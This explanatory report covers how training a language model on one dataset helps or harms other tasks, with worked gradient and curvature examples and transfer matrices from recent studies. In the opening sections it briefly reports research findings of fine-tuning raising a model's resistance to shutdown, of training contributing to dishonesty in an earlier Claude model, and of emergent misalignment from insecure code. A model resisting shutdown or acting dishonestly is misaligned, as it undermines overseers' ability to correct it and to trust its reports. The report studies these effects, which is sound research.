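# Interference and transfer between datasets in language model training

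## What it means for one dataset to affect another task

Training a language model on one kind of data can change its answers to questions on topics that data doesn't cover. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 150 everyday questions and answers, none of them about distress. The model then responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

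They found that dataset by searching for hidden side effects, but such effects also arise by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty. The company dropped this training for Opus 4.8. The new model did not repeat the misbehaviour in a simulated vending-machine business, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. It ended the simulated year with $2,992 or $5,787, depending on the effort setting, compared with $10,937 and $7,971 for Opus 4.7.

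In this report, the source dataset is the data whose effect researchers are studying, and the target task is the task on which they measure that effect. Transfer means that training on the source dataset improves performance on the target task, and interference means that it worsens performance.

### The stages at which datasets meet

A language model is a very large function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. A loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the training data. Training consists of many small steps. Each step takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.

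Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across web pages, books, code and other text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues on a smaller set of prompts with good answers. It can adjust every weight, or it can use LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The "dataset" at this stage is a set of prompts plus a scoring rule, and the text the model learns from changes as the model does.

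Within a stage, developers usually shuffle their datasets together, so the model trains on them jointly. Across stages, it trains on datasets in sequence, and the earlier data may never come back. If joint training damages one task, that task's loss rises and later batches push it down again, but in sequential training the later data may contain nothing that would repair the damage.

### Measuring the effect against a control

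The effect of a source dataset is a difference between two scores on the target task:

effect = score after training with the source data − score of a control model

The choice of control can change whether the source data appears to help or hurt. Suppose a team adds 1,000 source examples to its 1,000 target-task examples, and the model trained on both scores 73 out of 100.

| Control model | Control's score | Effect of the source data |
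|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 60 | +13 |
| Trained on the 1,000 target examples only | 75 | −2 |
| Trained on the 1,000 target examples and 1,000 neutral ones | 72 | +1 |

The 13 points in the first row are mostly the work of the target examples. The second row matters to someone who is deciding whether to add the source data, and the answer is no, since adding them costs two points. According to the third row, though, 1,000 examples of nothing in particular would have cost three points, so something in the content of the source data helps a little. (Gaps this small could also come from the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run.)

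Many studies train on the source data alone and compare the result with the starting model. Ye and colleagues had a second model score how clearly each answer showed the behaviour in question, from 0 to 1, and counted an effect only if the average score after training was above the 95% confidence interval for the starting model. This rules out much chance variation, but not changes that almost any fine-tuning would produce. Greater resistance to being shut down may be one such change, since it appeared with 67% of the 64 datasets they examined most closely. They attribute it to fine-tuning making the model readier to engage with questions about shutdown, which the starting model often answers with disclaimers or stock refusals. A comparison with a model trained equally on neutral data would help check for such general effects.

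In pretraining the problem takes another form, because a token of one kind of data can replace a token of another. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore uses two designs. The "competitive" design fixes the total at 132 billion tokens and raises the share of code from 0 to 90%. At 90%, only about 13 billion tokens of ordinary language remain. If language scores fall, the cause may be the added code or the lost language data. The "additive" design keeps all 132 billion language tokens and adds code until it makes up as much as half of the mixture. This removes no language data, but the models with more code also train on more tokens overall.

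### The first-order rule

For a single small training step, the effect on another task follows from the two gradients. Let θ be the list of all the model's parameters, L_A and L_B the losses on tasks A and B, and g_A and g_B their gradients. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A step on task A of size η (the learning rate) moves the parameters to

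θ′ = θ − η g_A

If the step is short, B's loss changes almost as it would on a straight slope:

L_B(θ′) ≈ L_B(θ) + g_B · (θ′ − θ)

The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Since θ′ − θ is −η g_A, the change in B's loss is

L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

A small gradient step on dataset A lowers the loss on B if their gradients have a positive dot product, and raises it if the dot product is negative. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, use this sign to define transfer and interference between two training examples. A dataset's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so the dot product for two datasets is the average over all pairs of examples, and a dataset that helps a target overall may well contain many examples that harm it.

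For example, a model might have two parameters, with g_A = (1, 2), g_B = (2, −2) and η = 0.01. The step on A lowers the first parameter by 0.01 and the second by 0.02. The first change reduces B's loss by 0.02 and the second increases it by 0.04, so B's loss rises by 0.02 overall. The formula gives the same answer, since the dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = −2 and −0.01 × −2 = 0.02. The same step lowers A's loss by about 0.05.

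Researchers often report the gradient cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. Here it is −2 / (√5 × √8), or about −0.32. The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. *GRACE* (2026), a method for selecting reasoning data, therefore uses it to compare steps without letting large gradients dominate. But the cosine doesn't measure the size of the effect. If g_A were ten times as long, the cosine would still be −0.32, but the predicted rise in B's loss would be 0.2.

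With the same numbers, a joint training step follows the sum of the gradients, (3, 0), and to first order lowers A's loss by 0.03 and B's by 0.06. Both tasks improve, but because their gradients conflict, each improves less than it would have on its own (0.05 and 0.08). In sequential training, the step on A does not include g_B, and B's loss rises. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) applies the rule to sequential training, with B as a task that the model learned earlier.

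*Harmony in Diversity* (2026) shows that the straight-line approximation predicts the correct sign whenever the size of g_A · g_B exceeds ½Kη|g_A|², where K is the fastest rate at which B's gradient can change along the step (a measure of curvature). In the example, that means 2 > 0.025K, so the sign is correct for any K below 80. With a learning rate ten times larger, K would have to be below 8 for the same guarantee.

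Measurements on real models support the rule fairly well, within limits. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested nine transformers with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. When they shifted the parameters along the loss gradient, the first-order term accounted for most of the change in loss up to the largest shift they tried. But in more than a third of the combinations of model and task pair, the order of two updates began to matter within that same range of step sizes.

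The rule is harder to apply to a whole fine-tuning run than to one step, because a run takes hundreds or thousands of steps and the gradients change direction along the way. The rule also implies that, for equal step sizes, A harms B exactly as much as B harms A. Measured effects can be asymmetric, and *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) lists asymmetric gains among the surprises in its experiments. The rule concerns loss, while most studies report accuracy, and loss can rise by 0.02 without changing any answers.

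### The parts of a model

A model's parameters are divided among its components, and some explanations of interference concern particular components. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. It computes new activations for each input, whereas its parameters change only during training.

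A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its parameters determine which tokens it copies from and what it copies. The MLP processes each token position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which becomes active when the incoming numbers fit a certain pattern and then adds to the MLP's output.

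A circuit is a set of attention heads and neurons that together carry out a task. Suppose "Dr Okafor" appears in a text, and "Dr" later appears again. In an early layer, one head stores at "Okafor" a record that the previous word was "Dr". In a later layer, a second head attends to "Okafor" because that record matches the current word, and makes "Okafor" more probable as the next word. The same two heads can complete a repeated variable name in a computer program. If training on code changes either head, it may therefore also change how the model handles names in a novel.

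### Early work on shared weights

Psychologists encountered the problem in much smaller networks. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 sums that involve adding one, until it got them all right, and then began to teach it the sums that involve adding two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. In the human experiments used for comparison, people forgot old word pairs gradually as they learned new ones. McCloskey and Cohen, and Ratcliff soon after them, called the network's failure catastrophic interference and attributed it to the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalise.

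In later experiments, Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, so a score of zero did not always mean that nothing remained. McRae and Hetherington found that first training a network on random samples from a highly regular domain eliminated catastrophic interference in its later learning. This second result is relevant to language models, which are trained at length on very regular material before fine-tuning.

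Sharing weights between tasks can also improve performance. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained networks on several tasks at once through one shared hidden layer and compared them with networks that learned each task alone. In one experiment, networks predicted a steering direction from simplified images of a road. A network that also learned to predict features such as the position of the road's edges had 16% lower steering error than the best single-task network, on the same images.

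To test whether the information in the extra tasks helped, or merely the presence of extra outputs, Caruana randomly shuffled the extra answers among the training images. This kept the answers' overall distribution but removed their connection to the road in each image, and the advantage disappeared. Joint training did not help every task. When a network predicted a robot's sensor readings at four distances, joint training cut the error at eight metres by 11% and raised it at one metre by about 3%, although the increase was not statistically significant.

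In these experiments the researcher picked a handful of tasks in advance, but a pretrained language model can do many things that nobody listed, and a fine-tuning dataset may affect any of them. One response is to fine-tune the same model separately on each of several datasets and test every resulting version on every task. The results form a transfer matrix, with source datasets as rows and target tasks as columns. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* does this for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, coding, logical inference, sentiment and toxicity detection, and reports gains and losses that often differed from what the similarity of the tasks would suggest.

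### What "unrelated" can mean

Datasets are most often called "unrelated" when their topics differ, as with film reviews and algebra, but they may still share a format. If both call for one-word answers, training on the reviews can teach a model to be brief, which may change its algebra score without changing its ability to do algebra. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* found that answer length in the source data influenced what the fine-tuned models wrote. Datasets can also share a topic but differ in format, as with bare sums and word problems, which both exercise arithmetic.

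In a stronger sense, a reader sees no connection at all between the dataset and the task. Ye and colleagues collect earlier cases of this, including sequences of numbers that gave a model a preference for a particular animal, and insecure computer code that made a model harmful in general (emergent misalignment). Whether a connection is visible depends on the reader, so they tested 21 machine-learning researchers. Each read samples from several of the datasets and chose, from a list of eight behaviours, the one they thought training would bring out. In 63% of trials, the researchers chose a behaviour that the dataset did induce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets induced several. On a stricter test, which counted only the behaviour for which the search had selected the dataset, they scored 21%, against 12.5% by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI,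 scored 57%.

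## Which training domains help or harm which others

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, built a transfer matrix for reinforcement learning. Every run began from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that had only been through pretraining, and used 5,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the update favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. (This widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO.)

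The logic problems were 36 types of knights-and-knaves puzzle, in which each character either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave), and the solver has to work out who is which. The science test was GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions. The transfer matrix below shows the change in accuracy from the start to the end of training, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
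|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the four domains improved mathematics accuracy by 18 points or more. Logic accuracy rose much less unless the model trained on logic itself. It started at about 21% and reached 97.7% after logic training, but only 32.9% after puzzles, 30.3% after mathematics and 25.9% after science. Transfer was far from symmetric, because logic training added 24 points in mathematics while mathematics training added 9 in logic.

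Some of the smaller differences may be noise. All four runs started from the same model, yet their first recorded mathematics scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, so the sources should not be ranked for mathematics by gaps of a few points. In science, the model started at about 10% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. It was probably often failing to give a usable answer, and some of the apparent transfer to science may be the model learning to finish with one.

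Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that pretraining had covered a lot of mathematics and very little of this kind of logic, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out existing mathematical ability.

### The order of training

The same team then trained models on two domains, one after the other. They scored these models in a separate final evaluation, where the model trained only on logic got 88.1%, compared with 97.7% in the matrix above. The numbers below can therefore be compared with each other but not with the matrix.

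A model trained only on mathematics scored 82.8% in mathematics, and one trained only on science scored 38.3% in science. Training on mathematics and then science gave slightly higher scores, 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. Reversing the order lowered them to 77.8% and 25.4%. Forgetting could explain the low science score, because science came first, but not the low mathematics score, because the model had only just finished training on mathematics. Training on science first must have made the model less able to learn mathematics.

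Science training also reduced logic scores, to 80.5% when it came first and 83.0% when it came second. Puzzle training, which looks more similar to logic, changed logic scores by at most about a point.

With three domains the gaps grew:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain only (three separate models) | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
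| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

In the third row, the model trained on logic last still scored 24 points below the model trained only on logic. The team tried all six orders of these three domains, and all six with puzzles in place of logic. In both sets, the three orders with mathematics before science had higher averages than the three with science before mathematics. That consistency is better evidence than any single gap, although it comes from one model and, judging by the published settings, one random seed. Mixing the domains gave the best average in both sets, but the mathematics score was higher with the best sequence than with the mixture.

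### The same model after fine-tuning

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) starts from the same base model but fine-tunes it on 14 million supervised examples before any reinforcement learning. It then uses reinforcement learning to train one copy each on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks (multi-step office work with software tools). Across nine benchmarks, these models had 36 scores outside their own training domains. Of these, 33 were higher than the fine-tuned starting model's, and the other three were less than a point lower.

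The effects were again lopsided. Agent training added 7.0 points on one version of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while coding training added 0.6 on the agent test. Mathematics training added 15.8 points on a subset of GPQA, more than the 11.1 from science training. In the matrix from *When Domains Interact*, mathematics was the weakest source for GPQA and science the strongest, even though both studies took their science problems from the same collection. The studies differ in several ways, but the fine-tuning stage is an obvious possible cause, since a model that can already present an answer well has less to gain from practice in presenting one.

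Another copy, trained on all five domains at once, scored 73.4% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition paper with 30 problems, compared with 70.4% for the copy trained on mathematics alone. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, so their scores can be compared problem by problem. According to the paper's text, the mixed model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on three, but the printed scores for the individual problems show 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties.

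Neither count shows that gains are more common than losses. A two-sided sign test treats each problem that isn't a tie as a coin toss and calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The result is about 44% for 16 against 11 and about 66% for 12 against 9.

The changes on some individual problems are much too large to come from luck in sampling 64 answers. The success rate on one problem rose from 5% to 55%, and on another it fell from 81% to 58%. The three largest gains add up to more than the net improvement, so without those three problems the mixed model would have scored slightly lower than the model trained on mathematics alone. It is less clear that the other domains caused these changes, because each kind of training was run only once. A second run on mathematics alone, with a different seed, might also have solved a somewhat different set of problems.

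*To Mix or To Merge* also contains a case of apparent interference that does not show up on the nine benchmarks. In a separate test, the models judged whether their own written reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The mixed model averaged only 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the fine-tuned starting model and between 77.0 and 91.1 for the five single-domain models. Part of this gap could be due to format, because any verdict that the scoring program could not read counted as "insufficient".

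### Mathematics as a source

Developers use mathematics more than any other domain for this kind of reinforcement learning, so it matters whether the benefits transfer to other domains. Results differ across transfer matrices. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 problems from each of six domains. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the weakest sources overall. Training on a random sample from all six domains beat training on any one domain for every target, even when the target was the domain trained on.

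*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a set of four domains. Mathematics was the strongest source and improved the other three domains by up to 25.9 points. It was also the hardest domain to improve by training on the others, whereas in *When Domains Interact* it was the easiest. Training on SQL database queries made mathematics 4 points worse. These figures compare statistical guarantees about accuracy, not raw scores.

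How well training on mathematics transfers depends on the model, the particular problems and the other domains in the comparison. The scoring rule also matters. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) compares automatic checkers with reward models, which are models trained to rate answers. Reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. With a checker, however, gains on open-ended chat levelled off whatever the prompts were.

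### Code in pretraining

Computer code has attracted the most attention of any pretraining domain. According to Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, earlier studies mostly found that adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language, and one put the best share of code at about 25%.

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. They then calculated the correlation coefficient r between the share of code and the score on each of 20 benchmarks. It ranges from −1 (scores fall in a straight line as code increases) to 1 (scores rise in a straight line), with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

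Correlations (r) differed in sign among the benchmarks that the team had grouped as "commonsense". For HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, r was −0.94 in the 1-billion-parameter models. (This is the value in the text, but a figure caption assigns it to the smaller models and gives −0.80 for the larger ones.) For PIQA, which is about handling physical objects, r was −0.77, and for SIQA, which is about social situations, it was 0.51. Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may still support more abstract reasoning.

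The design can't establish that, because the share of code never changed on its own:

| Mixture | Web text | Code | Reference works and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Balanced | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Code-heavy | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Whenever the share of code went up by 10 points, web text went down by 20 and reference material went up by 10, so a correlation of −0.94 with code is also a correlation of +0.94 with web text. HellaSwag scores may have fallen because the models were trained on less than half as much ordinary web text, and the code may have done no harm.

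Another weakness is that there are only nine mixtures, which combine three sets of proportions with three sources of web text. One of those sources always came with a different code collection from the other two. Even if all nine mixtures were independent, r would have to be beyond about ±0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. HellaSwag's correlation is well beyond that, but SIQA's is only 0.51, and with 20 benchmarks a few correlations of that size would turn up by chance. Some correlations also changed with model size. For MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, r was 0.12 in the smaller models and −0.68 in the larger ones.

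Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They removed standalone programs but kept texts that mix code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then scaled up all the remaining kinds of data in proportion to keep the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained with the programs were much better at programming but about 14% worse on mathematics benchmarks overall. The drop was largest on hard problems and small on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

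This may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier studies, which treated all code as one category. Zhao and colleagues think the benefit came from the mixed texts, which show step-by-step reasoning, and not from the programs. But because the total number of tokens was fixed, their result shows only that programs were less useful for mathematics than the data that replaced them.

Including mathematics data improved results in competitive programming by up to 37% but reduced performance on reasoning about code by up to 17%. Both are programming skills, so a single "coding" score could have hidden the loss.

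### Pairs of languages

Human languages allow a much larger matrix, because it is possible to collect the same amount of text in each. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small models on each of 83 languages and on every possible pair. These were encoders, which learn to fill in hidden words in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. For the effect of language B on language A, they calculated

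effect = (loss on A, trained on A alone − loss on A, trained on A and B) / loss on A, trained on A alone

If a model trained on Welsh alone had a loss of 4.0 on Welsh, and one trained on Welsh and Greek had a loss of 4.4, the effect of Greek on Welsh would be −0.1, meaning the loss was 10% higher with Greek added.

All the values were negative except one, for Bosnian, which improved slightly when the model also learned Croatian. The harm is partly due to the experiment's design, because every model trained for 10,000 steps, so a model with two languages trained less on each. But that handicap was the same for every partner language, so it can't explain why some partners did more harm than others.

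Alastruey and colleagues found that language family was a poor predictor of which languages interfere with each other. Pairs within a family did not tend to lose less than pairs from different families. Families did differ in how much their languages were affected by any partner, with Germanic and Semitic languages affected less and Celtic and Turkic languages more. Script was a better predictor than family, since languages that shared a script tended to interfere less with each other. The similarity of the two languages in existing multilingual models predicted very little.

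Again, how much one dataset harmed another did not reliably predict the harm in the other direction. Welsh data did little harm to performance on the datasets it was paired with, but those datasets greatly harmed performance on Welsh.

To test whether the matrix held for larger models, the team trained 24-layer models on Greek, Burmese and Dutch with various partner languages and tested them on classifying short requests. On one of the two tests, Greek alone scored 45.8%. It averaged 42.7% with partners that the matrix rated as mild and 40.2% with partners it rated as harmful. The direction was the same for Burmese and Dutch. With four partners at once, however, the choice of partners changed scores by less than half a point, while having four partners of either kind lowered scores by 6 to 13 points.

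Relatedness between languages can still matter under other conditions. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained models on English and one of 15 other languages, varying how late in training they introduced English. They tested the models on 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and compared each model with one trained only on English. They counted the pairs that only the bilingual model got right separately from those that only the English model got right, because equal gains and losses would cancel out in the overall score.

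When both languages were present from the start, the losses were not clearly related to the other language's syntactic distance from English (absolute rank correlation 0.37, p = 0.175). When English was added three quarters of the way through training, more distant languages caused clearly larger losses (0.74, p = 0.002). Those models also saw much less English, so the change may come from weak English as well as from an entrenched first language. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the 83-language matrix, because syntactic distance is more fine-grained than language family, and a grammar test is a narrower measure than overall loss.

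### What an explanation has to account for

All of these matrices are asymmetric, across models and types of training. The first-order rule predicts equal effects in both directions, so it cannot explain this. Some of the asymmetry may come from measurement. A point of accuracy on knights and knaves does not represent the same amount of learning as a point in mathematics, and gains are easy on a target that the starting model fails for trivial reasons. But the Welsh result uses relative changes in loss, so differences between accuracy scales cannot explain its asymmetry.

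The rule also has trouble explaining why training order matters. Two short steps, one on mathematics and one on science, should have the same combined effect in either order. Over whole training runs, however, the order changed average accuracy by up to 14 points. Explaining this requires identifying how the first stage changes the model in a way that alters the effect of the next.

Gains and losses within one benchmark are easier to reconcile with the rule, since a dataset's gradient can agree with the gradients of some test problems and conflict with those of others. They are hard to explain if a domain such as "mathematics" or "commonsense" is a single ability that rises or falls as a whole. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but it is unclear how many, because few of these studies repeated a run with a new seed to see how many answers would have changed anyway.

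## How an update for one task changes the loss on another

Training on a new task can seriously damage a model's performance on a task it has already learned well, even though the first-order rule predicts little harm. In the sequences described above, mathematics training left a science-trained model about 13 points worse at science. The rule predicts little harm because once further training on task A no longer lowers its loss, A's gradient is close to zero, and so is its dot product with any other task's gradient.

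### The second-order term

The rule treats the loss as a straight slope. Near a good setting of the weights, the loss is shaped more like a valley, level at the bottom and rising on both sides. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises, and can be large in one direction and small in another.

Let δ be the whole change in the parameters that later training on B makes. Let H be the Hessian of A's loss, a square table that records how fast each entry of A's gradient changes as each parameter changes. After a fraction s of the movement, A's gradient has gone from g_A to about g_A + sHδ, so the slope of A's loss along the path is g_A · δ + s δᵀHδ. The average value of s along the way is ½, which gives

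damage to A ≈ g_A · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

We calculate δᵀHδ by multiplying each entry of H by the two entries of δ that match its row and column, then adding the results.

Suppose A's loss has zero gradient, with curvature 100 along the first of two parameters and 1 along the second. If later training moves the parameters by δ = (0.1, 1), A's loss rises by ½ × (100 × 0.1² + 1 × 1²) = 1.0. Half of that increase comes from the first parameter, which accounts for only about 1% of the squared movement. A movement of the same length would raise the loss by about 0.5 if it were entirely along the second parameter, and by about 50 if entirely along the first.

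This formula allows for the asymmetry in the transfer matrices. The damage to each task depends on that task's curvature and the movement caused by the other task, so two tasks can damage each other by different amounts. The formula does not explain why a model trained on science first then learned less mathematics, because it covers only forgetting.

### Four domains in sequence

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) applied this account to reinforcement learning. They trained a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on code, mathematics, question answering (QA) and creative writing, in that order, with 5,120 examples of each. The table shows the model's scores after each stage.

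| Tested on | Start | After code | After mathematics | After QA | After writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| QA | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
| Creative writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |

The mathematics score fell by almost nine points after the mathematics stage, mostly during QA training. Training on QA first and mathematics second did much less harm to the earlier task. A model trained on QA alone scored 63.31 on QA, and 63.00 after mathematics training.

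The cosine between the mathematics and QA gradients stayed close to zero throughout and did not show this conflict. However, Ding and colleagues measured it in a separate run that trained on all four domains jointly, so it is not a direct measurement of the gradients in the sequence. In that run, the two domains' gradients consistently conflicted in some attention and MLP modules and consistently agreed in others, but even these cosines were small.

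QA training might have overwritten the same neurons that mathematics training had changed. To check, the team trained a separate model on each domain and found the 10% of MLP neurons in each layer that had changed most. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, whereas two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.05. The most active neurons overlapped much more. Their overlap was 0.515 for mathematics and QA, so about two thirds of the neurons most active in one domain were also among the most active in the other. It was below 0.3 between creative writing and the other domains.

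These are correlations across six pairs of domains. They fit the idea that QA training altered neurons that mathematics relies on, but a neuron's activity is only a crude sign that the model relies on it. Attribution methods are more direct because they estimate how much each component contributes to an answer. Overlap also doesn't show whether training on one domain helps or harms the other. Where code and mathematics training had changed the same neurons, the changes were mostly in the same direction. Mathematics and QA changes opposed each other in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21.

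Ding and colleagues next tested whether QA training had moved the model in directions to which the mathematics loss was sensitive. They selected neurons and small units of the attention heads where QA training had made large changes that opposed the earlier mathematics changes, and for neurons they also considered shared activity. They then estimated the curvature of the mathematics loss along the QA changes to these units and to randomly chosen ones. At the end of the mathematics stage, curvature was 4.5 times as high for the selected units as for random units spread over the layers in the same way, and 7.4 times as high as for random units matched only in total number. A smaller measuring step gave ratios of about 4 and 5.

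The advantage did not last. After 150 steps of QA training the ratios had fallen to 1.3 and 2.2, and by the end of that stage the curvature along the selected direction was negative. These changes in curvature matter because the formula at the start of this section is an approximation. Ding and colleagues prove an exact version for any smooth loss, which replaces H with a weighted average of the curvature along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. The theorem shows how to divide the damage into a gradient part and a curvature part, but they measured curvature only at single points, so nobody has measured how large each part was in this model.

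### Undoing the damage

The team also reset some of the QA-trained model's weights to their values before QA training. Resetting 1.3% of the MLP neurons, chosen by the same criteria, recovered 20.4% of the mathematics score lost to QA. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons recovered none of it. A larger reset, covering 9.8% of neurons and attention units, recovered 57.4% of the lost score and lowered the QA score by only 0.13 points.

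This is evidence that the selected changes caused part of the damage, but weaker evidence about why. There was no random comparison at the 9.8% level. At 1.3%, ranking neurons by shared activity alone did as well as the full criteria, provided the ranking took the same number of neurons from each layer, so the choice of layers may matter as much as the choice of neurons.

In a second intervention, training the model from the end of the sequence on mathematics again raised its mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04 and changed the other three scores by less than a point. The four scores then averaged 66.39, compared with 65.62 for joint training and 65.82 for a final round of training on all four domains.

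In the two-parameter example, moving the parameters a short way back repairs much of the damage to A. With a learning rate of 0.005, each gradient step on A halves the displacement along the first parameter (curvature 100) but shrinks it by only 0.5% along the second. After five steps, the damage has fallen from 1.0 to 0.48, although the parameters have covered only about a tenth of the distance back. Training on A first corrects displacements along high-curvature directions, where a given displacement does the most damage, and leaves most of the change from B in place.

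Ding and colleagues prove a general version, but it assumes plain gradient descent and positive curvature along the relevant directions. Their runs used a different kind of optimiser, and the negative curvature they found casts some doubt on the second assumption. The retraining was also not especially quick, taking 135 steps compared with 180 for the original mathematics stage, which had started from a similar score. A second model, from the Phi family, needed only 45 steps, but QA training had lowered its score by only 0.6 points. All these results come from single runs.

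### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

An older response to interference is to alter the gradients themselves during joint training. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a method of this kind called PCGrad. It leaves two gradients alone if their cosine is positive. If the cosine is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

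With the earlier example gradients, g_A = (1, 2) and g_B = (2, −2), the dot product is −2 and |g_B|² is 8, so g_A′ = (1.5, 1.5). A step along g_A′ leaves B's loss unchanged to first order. Adjusting g_B in the same way gives g_B′ = (2.4, −1.2). The combined step of (3.9, 0.3) lowers A's loss by 0.045 and B's by 0.072, compared with 0.03 and 0.06 for the plain sum. Part of that gain comes from the longer step.

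The method changes the gradient very little when the tasks' gradients are nearly at right angles. At a cosine of −0.01, the part it removes is only 1% as long as the gradient, and at zero it removes nothing. It also needs a gradient for each task at every step. In sequential training, the gradient of a well-learned earlier task is almost entirely sampling noise, even if its data are still available.

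Even when gradients clearly conflict, methods that alter them to remove the conflict have limited benefits. *Recon* (2023) found that these methods reduced the number of conflicts between tasks only slightly, and in some cases increased it. With three or more tasks, removing one task's conflict with a second can create a conflict with a third. PCGrad therefore handles the tasks in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad's proof of convergence covers only two tasks.

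### Updates that reverse each other

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, studied how one update affects the work of the update before it. For each token in a fixed set of answers, they recorded the change in its log-probability after the first update (u) and after the second (d). If an update on mathematics lowers a token's log-probability by 0.02 and an update on chat then raises it by 0.015, the chat update has undone three quarters of the earlier change. The team calls this backtracking, and over N tokens it equals

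backtracking = −(1/N) Σ uᵢdᵢ

They prove that for two small updates δ₁ and δ₂, this is approximately −δ₁ᵀFδ₂. F is the Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities and describes how sensitive the model's output is to each change in the parameters. Like the damage formula, this quantity is second-order, but it describes the interaction between two updates rather than the effect of one. Measuring it takes little compute because it requires only token probabilities before and after each update.

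Lin and colleagues ran 32 small trials with Qwen3-4B, each with one update on mathematics followed by one on chat. They measured damage as how much the chat update lowered the log-probability of a separate set of mathematics answers. Damage had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the amount of backtracking that began with a fall in probability (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). Its correlation with gradient conflict was −0.19 across all trained parameters and −0.22 when they counted conflict module by module.

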